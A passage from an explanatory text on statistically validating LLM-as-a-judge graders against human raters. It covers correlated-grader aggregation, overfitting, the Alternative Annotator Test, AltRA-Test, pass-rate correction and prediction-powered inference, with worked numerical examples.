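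AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* reports that fitting a regression to a small set of human labels cut the largest error to 1.2%, half that of the best panel. A simpler calculation shows why a few labels can help so much. Suppose the labels show that a grader accepts 96% of correct feedback and 75% of incorrect feedback. If it accepts 93.9% of a new batch, the share that is actually correct is (0.939 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75) = 90%. This corrects the overall share but doesn't identify which accepted items are wrong.

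### Discounting graders that agree too closely

Counting graders that always agree as separate votes can reverse the combined verdict. For example, graders A and B might each be right 80% of the time and always give the same verdict, while grader C is right 90% of the time. If A and B pass a text, C fails it, and passes and failures are equally common, then counting three separate votes gives odds of 4 × 4 to 9 in favor of a pass, or 64%. But B's verdict adds no information to A's, so the correct odds are 4 to 9, and the text has a 69% chance of being a failure.

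Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, developed a method at Amazon that makes this kind of adjustment. With $v_j = 1$ if grader $j$ passes the text and 0 otherwise, it calculates

$$\log\frac{P(\text{pass})}{P(\text{fail})} = b_0 + \sum_j a_j v_j + \sum_{j<k} b_{jk}\, v_j v_k$$

The first sum is an ordinary weighted vote. The second lets agreement between two particular graders count for less than two separate votes, or for more. A simpler version drops the second sum and adjusts only the weights. Here is the accuracy of six graders combined in different ways:

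| | Relevance of a passage | Toxicity of a comment | Correctness of a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Weighted vote | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Adjusted weights only | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Full method | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

Kohli found that standard reweighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent graders, and concluded that no weighting scheme could overcome correlated errors. The Amazon results suggest that this conclusion is too strong. The methods Kohli tried assume that graders err independently, and the formula for effective votes assumes a panel whose members have equal weight. However, Balasubramanian and colleagues compare their method only with other voting methods, so their table doesn't show whether it beats the best single grader.

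The method estimates the weights from the pattern of the six graders' votes on 1,000 to 3,000 texts, without human labels. That saves money, but the votes alone would not reveal a mistake that all six graders make, whereas human ratings of a small sample could.

### Fitting the rated texts too closely

All the methods that learn from human ratings can also pick up chance patterns in the rated texts. With 80 rated texts, a useless grader's scores will typically correlate with the human ratings at about 0.11, positively or negatively. Someone who tries 50 unrelated useless graders can expect the best to reach about 0.25 by luck, but its correlation on new texts will average zero. Fifty versions of one prompt resemble each other, so luck raises the best correlation by less, but the best version's correlation is still likely to be higher than it would be on new texts.

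Flexible methods are especially prone to overfitting small samples. Ryan and colleagues also tested MetaMetrics, an earlier method that uses a more flexible kind of regression to combine existing metrics. Its correlations with human ratings were positive for simplified sentences and chatbot answers, which some of those metrics were designed for, but −0.214 for product descriptions and −0.119 for travel plans. Likely causes include overfitting and metrics that didn't suit the tasks.

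The usual protection against overfitting is to set some ratings aside before any fitting and use them only for the final test. If there are too few ratings for that, one can fit the grader on four-fifths of the texts, test it on the rest, and repeat until each fifth has been used for testing. Every choice, including the wording of the criterion, has to be made afresh in each round, because choosing the wording on all the texts first would let the test ratings influence the fit.

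The split between fitting and test data also has to match the intended use. In SummEval, all 16 summaries of an article should go in the same set, because a grader fitted to some of them has an advantage on the others. If the grader will score summaries from new systems, some systems should be held out for testing too.

### New raters, new tasks and better texts

Testing a fitted grader on held-out ratings from the same people and task can't show whether it will match other raters or work on other tasks. A grader fitted to the ratings of SummEval's experts would fail to match those of its crowdworkers, which have almost no relation to the experts' ratings. Similarly, weights learned from product descriptions may be wrong for travel plans, where customers care about other things.

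Even the best-fitting regression line for one set of texts can underestimate how much better a new set is. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, suppose a new system's texts are one point better by human ratings, and the grader responds to quality as it did before. The grader's average score rises by only 0.25, and since the fitted slope is 1, the rescaled average rises by 0.25 too. In general, the rescaled scores reflect only a fraction $r^2$ of the improvement.

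## How can one test whether a grader may stand in for human raters?

Suppose a grader agrees with people on 90 of 100 randomly chosen texts. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 96%.

With only 100 texts, it is hard to tell good graders apart. Suppose grader A agrees with people on 90 texts and grader B on 85. If only A agrees with people on 12 texts and only B does on 7, the other 81 don't help to choose between them, because both graders agree with people or neither does. Two equally good graders would split the remaining 19 texts at least this unevenly about 36% of the time.

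A large sample gives a much narrower interval. *ReFigBench* (2026) tests how well AI systems rebuild scientific figures as PowerPoint slides. It checked an automatic grader against people on 2,990 comparisons in which the person had a clear preference. The grader and the person agreed on 72.4% of them, with an interval of 70.7% to 74.1%. But on the 306 comparisons where the grader's two scores were less than two points apart, agreement was 46.7%, no better than chance.

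These figures change if the texts are related. Suppose the 100 texts are ten summaries each of ten articles, and the grader's errors on summaries of the same article have a correlation of 0.2. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large as it would be for unrelated texts. The 100 texts give about as much precision as 36 unrelated ones, and the interval widens to about 10 points either way.

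### Comparing the grader with a person

Even a precise agreement figure doesn't show on its own whether a grader is good enough. A common informal standard, stated in *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), is that a grader performs at human level if it agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. Applying this standard requires a good estimate of how often people agree, but researchers often have only a few texts that two people labeled.

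In *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), two people labeled 100 items between them, but only 22 items had labels from both. They agreed on 20 of those, or 90.9%, with a 95% interval of roughly 72% to 97%. The grader agreed with one person on 93.9% of 82 items and with the other on 90.0% of 40. These samples are too small to tell whether the grader is several points better or worse than a person.

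*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.395 between two people on 30 shared items, and 0.405 to 0.469 between people and the grader. The paper takes the similar values as a sign that most of the errors come from ambiguous labels rather than a fault in the grader. Thirty items are too few to support much of a conclusion. If the two labels were about equally common, the confidence interval for the human kappa would run from about 0.07 to 0.72.

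### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison with a person into a yes-or-no test. It needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 texts, and works as follows:

1. leave out one rater;
2. for each text, measure how close the grader is to the remaining raters, and how close the left-out rater is to them;
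3. calculate the share of texts on which the grader is at least as close as the rater, and the share on which the rater is at least as close as the grader, so that ties count for both;
4. test whether the grader's share is greater than the rater's share minus an allowance, ε, for the grader's lower cost;
5. repeat this for every rater, and correct for the number of tests;
6. calculate the winning rate, which is the share of raters for whom the corrected test is significant.

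The grader passes if its winning rate is at least 0.5. For labels, closeness is the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label. For numerical scores, it is based on the root mean squared difference.

Suppose raters A, B and C score a summary 4, 4 and 2, and the grader gives it a 4. When C is left out, the grader is closer than C to the remaining raters, since it matches both and C is two points away. When A or B is left out, the remaining scores are 4 and 2, and the grader ties with the left-out rater because both gave a 4.

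Here are invented results for 100 such summaries, with an allowance of 0.1:

| Rater left out | Grader closer | Tie | Rater closer | Grader's share | Rater's share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 64 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| B | 20 | 64 | 16 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.011 |
| C | 34 | 50 | 16 | 0.84 | 0.66 | < 0.001 |

The p-values come from a t-test. Score each text 1 if the rater is closer, −1 if the grader is closer and 0 for a tie. If $\bar{d}$ is the average of these scores, $s$ their standard deviation and $n$ the number of texts, then

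$$t = \frac{\bar{d} - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

For rater B, $\bar{d}$ is −0.04 and $s$ is 0.60, so $t$ is −0.14 / 0.060 = −2.3.

Calderon and colleagues correct for multiple tests with the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins among all wins. With three raters and a 5% limit, the procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.009, the next with 0.018 and the largest with 0.027. The grader wins against B and C but not A, so its winning rate is 2/3 and it passes.

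The grader passes only narrowly. With no allowance for cost, it would win only against C and so fail the test. It would also fail if there were only 50 summaries with results in the same proportions, because the p-value for B would rise to about 0.05. A grader can therefore fail simply because there were too few texts.

Calderon and colleagues recommend comparing graders by each grader's average share, which is 0.83 in this example, instead of by its winning rate. With three raters, the winning rate can take only four values.

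### Which graders passed?

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on six models with four prompting techniques, using ten datasets with 3 to 13 raters each. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination of model and technique passed. Closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did better than open ones such as Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Including worked examples in the prompt generally helped, but chain-of-thought prompting and combining several answers did not help similarly.

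Passing on nine of ten datasets is weaker evidence than it seems, because graders were tried in 24 combinations on each dataset (six models times four techniques), and the correction for multiple tests accounts only for the number of raters, not the 24 combinations.

### Weak raters and rare failures

The test is easy to pass if the human raters are bad. Suppose three people answer yes-or-no questions and each is right only 60% of the time, independently. A grader that flips a coin would be closer than the left-out rater to the other two on 12% of the questions, and the left-out rater would be closer on 14%. This 2-point difference is well within an allowance of 10 points, so with 300 questions the coin-flipping grader would usually pass.

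Checking how well the raters agree with each other would expose this problem, since their kappa would be about 0.04. It would not expose raters who agree with each other but judge the wrong thing. As Narayanan found with SummEval's experts and crowdworkers, two panels can each be consistent and still barely agree with each other. Passing the test therefore shows only that a grader can stand in for the kind of rater used in it.

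A grader can also agree with the majority of human raters more closely than most individual raters do and still miss the cases that matter. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether LLM graders could find faulty items in BLiMP, a grammar test made of sentence pairs. About 5.5% of the pairs were faulty.

| | Agreement with the human majority | Share of faulty pairs found |
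|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.87 | 47% |
| LLM graders | 0.94–0.95 | 9–20% |

The graders agreed with the majority slightly more often than a panel of five people did (0.934), but a program that flagged nothing would have scored about 0.945. Only 16% of the single person's flags were correct, but replacing people with these graders would still leave most of the faulty pairs in the benchmark. Calderon and colleagues suggest a modified test for data in which some labels are much rarer than others.

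Passing also means only that the grader is about as good as one human rater. If a project averages three people's ratings, a grader that matches one of them may still be worse than that average.

### Raters who label different texts

The Alternative Annotator Test assumes that the same people rate all the texts. But crowdworkers may stop after a few items, and experts may have time for only a few long documents. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (Fandina, Amram and colleagues, 2025) describes a shortage of experts for old programming languages such as COBOL. Medicine has the same shortage. In *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), the median study had three expert validators, and 13 of the 49 studies had none.

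SnipVote's *LLM Judge Validation Under Sparse Overlap* (2026) is an AI-written summary of a September 2026 paper of the same name. It reports that when pairs of raters had only 5% of the items in common, validation could lead to the wrong decision about deploying a grader 25% of the time, and pick the wrong grader out of ten 65% of the time. It recommends about 25% overlap unless the grader is a borderline case. It also recommends spreading the shared items over informative groups of texts, which can halve wrongful rejections compared with choosing the items at random.

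These figures are secondhand, and whether a given percentage is enough must also depend on the number of items. A 5% overlap is only 20 texts out of 400, about the same number as in the workflow study, but it is 500 texts out of 10,000, which is enough for many purposes.

Overlap, or labeling the same text more than once, takes time that could go to labeling new texts. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result that, with a large enough budget, labeling more items can be better than relabeling the same ones. That result depends on particular assumptions about two-way comparisons, and comparing the grader with a person still requires some overlap.

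Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, avoid the need for shared raters altogether. The group includes all three of the people who devised the original test. Their new version needs at least three human labels per text, but it doesn't matter who gave them:

1. draw texts at random with replacement, and three human labels for each;
2. calculate Krippendorff's alpha for these labels;
3. replace one label per text with the grader's, and calculate alpha again;
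4. repeat many times, and pass the grader if alpha stays above a minimum in at least about 95% of the repetitions.

The minimum alpha for the mixed panel depends on how much the human raters disagree. By default, the grader may increase disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha, by up to 10%. If the human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so the mixed panel needs an alpha above 0.56. If the human alpha is 0.90, the mixed panel needs an alpha above 0.89.

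Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Eleven of the datasets didn't meet the requirements of the earlier tests. With the default prompt, graders passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). With the best of five prompts for each combination, they passed in 95 (47%). Whether a grader passed depended mostly on the dataset. The test often needed only about 100 texts.

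In simulations, the new test also made better decisions than the original. Those simulations treat human errors as random noise around a true label, so they can't show how well the test works when raters share a mistaken idea of the criterion. Omar and colleagues recommend the new test only when human alpha is at least 0.2, which would exclude the raters who were easy to match with coin flips.

### Letting the grader decide only some cases

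A grader that can't replace people on every text may still replace them on the texts where it is most confident. Ni (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, asked how much of the work of checking AI agents a grader could take over while keeping its error rate on those cases below 10%. A small grader trained for the job could take over 30% to 59% of the work, depending on the dataset. It was the only grader tested, including leading general-purpose models, to meet the error limit on both main datasets.

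Many agents had attempted the same tasks, so their results were related. A method that ignored this could allow 98% of the cases to be automated, but the true error rate exceeded the limit in 17.5% of resamples. Ni's method resamples whole tasks instead of single attempts, and it worked in every setting tested. Methods with a strict guarantee for small samples allowed no automation with realistic numbers of tasks.

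### Correcting a pass rate

Often the aim is to estimate what share of the texts is good rather than to judge each one. A grader can overestimate or underestimate that share. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, the grader disagreed with two people who agreed with each other on 93 items, and it was too lenient on 84 of them. In *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026), a grader checked 292 attempts to combine conflicting changes to programs. It passed none of the bad attempts and only 64.6% of the acceptable ones. The counts imply that it passed 40% of all attempts, while people accepted 62%.

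The earlier example of feedback on student programs used a grader's error rates on a labeled sample to correct its total. For the general formula, let $q_1$ be the share of good texts that the grader passes, $q_0$ the share of bad texts that it fails, and $\theta$ the true share of good texts. The grader's expected pass rate is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

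Suppose the grader passes 80% of all texts, including 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. It fails the other 70% of the bad ones, so $q_0$ is 0.7. The corrected rate is (0.8 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.5 / 0.6 = 83%. Out of 1,000 texts, 833 are good and 167 are bad. The grader passes 750 of the good ones and 50 of the bad ones, for a total of 800, or 80%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traces the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. The 2025 paper shows that a grader with these error rates overestimates a system's share of good texts if the true share is below 75%, and underestimates it if the true share is higher. The uncorrected rates therefore also understate the gap between systems: if the true rates were 83% and 50%, this grader would give 80% and 60%.

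The correction adds uncertainty, because $q_1$ and $q_0$ are themselves estimates. With $n$ texts scored by the grader alone, and human labels for $m_1$ good texts and $m_0$ bad ones, the variance is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \theta^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1} + (1-\theta)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

If the grader scored 1,000 texts and people labeled 100 good texts and 100 bad ones, the 95% interval for the corrected 83% runs from about 74% to 93%. Most of the uncertainty comes from $q_1$, since most of the texts are good. Labeling 150 good texts and 50 bad ones would narrow the interval from ±9.5 points to ±8.6. The interval for the uncorrected 80% is narrower, from 77.5% to 82.5%, but does not contain the true value.

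Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a small pilot sample, perhaps ten texts of each kind, and using it to decide how to divide the rest. Picking texts that the grader passed and counting them as the good ones distorts both error rates.

They also give an example in which about 200 labels narrow the full width of the interval to less than 10 points. That case is unusually easy because the grader passes 30% of the texts and has the same error rates, so the estimated share of good texts is zero and the interval can't extend any lower.

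When a grader is weak, the formula's denominator is small, which magnifies errors. If the grader passes 90% of good texts and 80% of bad ones, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of 1 percentage point in the observed pass rate becomes an error of 10 points in the corrected one.

The formula also assumes that the error rates from the labeled texts hold for the new ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of labels to correct scores for several models. Suppose a new system's bad texts are more persuasive, so the grader passes 50% of them instead of 30%. If 70% of the system's texts are good, the observed rate is 78%, and correcting it with the old error rates gives 80%. More labels from the old system would reduce the uncertainty around this estimate but would not bring it closer to 70%.

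### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a more general way to combine a few human ratings with many automatic ones. It also works for averages on a 1-to-5 scale. For the average rating, the estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j - \lambda g_j)$$

Here $g$ is a grader's score and $h$ a human rating. The first sum covers $N$ texts that only the grader scored, and the second covers $n$ randomly chosen texts that people rated too. In the basic version, the weight $\lambda$ is 1. If the grader's scores average 3.9 on 10,000 summaries that only it scored, and average 0.3 points above the human ratings on the 200 summaries that both rated, the estimate is $3.9 - 0.3 = 3.6$.

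A later version, PPI++, chooses the weight from the data. A useless grader gets a weight near 0, which leaves just the average human rating. With a very large $N$ and the best weight, the variance is $1-r^2$ times that of the human ratings alone, where $r$ is Pearson's correlation between the grader and people. If $r$ is 0.6, using the grader with 200 human ratings gives an estimate as precise as about 312 human ratings alone. A constant difference in strictness between the grader and people cancels out.

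For the grader that passes 80% of texts, one can calculate how many human labels it takes to estimate the share of good texts to within 5 points either way. These figures assume that the grader has scored a practically unlimited number of texts:

| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Correction from error rates, half good and half bad texts | 580 |
| Correction from error rates, random sample | 470 |
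| Human labels alone, no grader | 215 |
| PPI with a weight of 1 | 205 |
| PPI with the best weight | 150 |

With this grader, the error-rate correction needs more than twice as many human labels as using human labels alone, while PPI with the best weight needs about 30% fewer. A better grader would improve every method that uses one. Lee and colleagues work out when their correction beats using human labels alone.

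Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased when the new texts contain a different share of good ones than the labeled sample, provided the error rates stay the same. PPI and similar methods can become biased in that case. The correction therefore suits someone who has labels from an earlier batch, while PPI is the better choice for someone who can have people rate a random sample of the current texts.

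Recent work applies these ideas to planning an evaluation as well as analyzing it. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) treats human ratings as the main data and the grader's scores as cheap supporting information, and calculates how many of each a study needs. It criticizes the habit of collecting human ratings to validate a grader and then discarding them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces evalstats, a tool for drawing conclusions from small samples.

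Most of these methods assume that the choice of texts for people to rate doesn't depend on earlier ratings. Rankings of chatbots often violate this assumption, because it is efficient to collect more votes on pairs of models that are still close. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends PPI so that the intervals remain valid when earlier votes determine which models people compare next.
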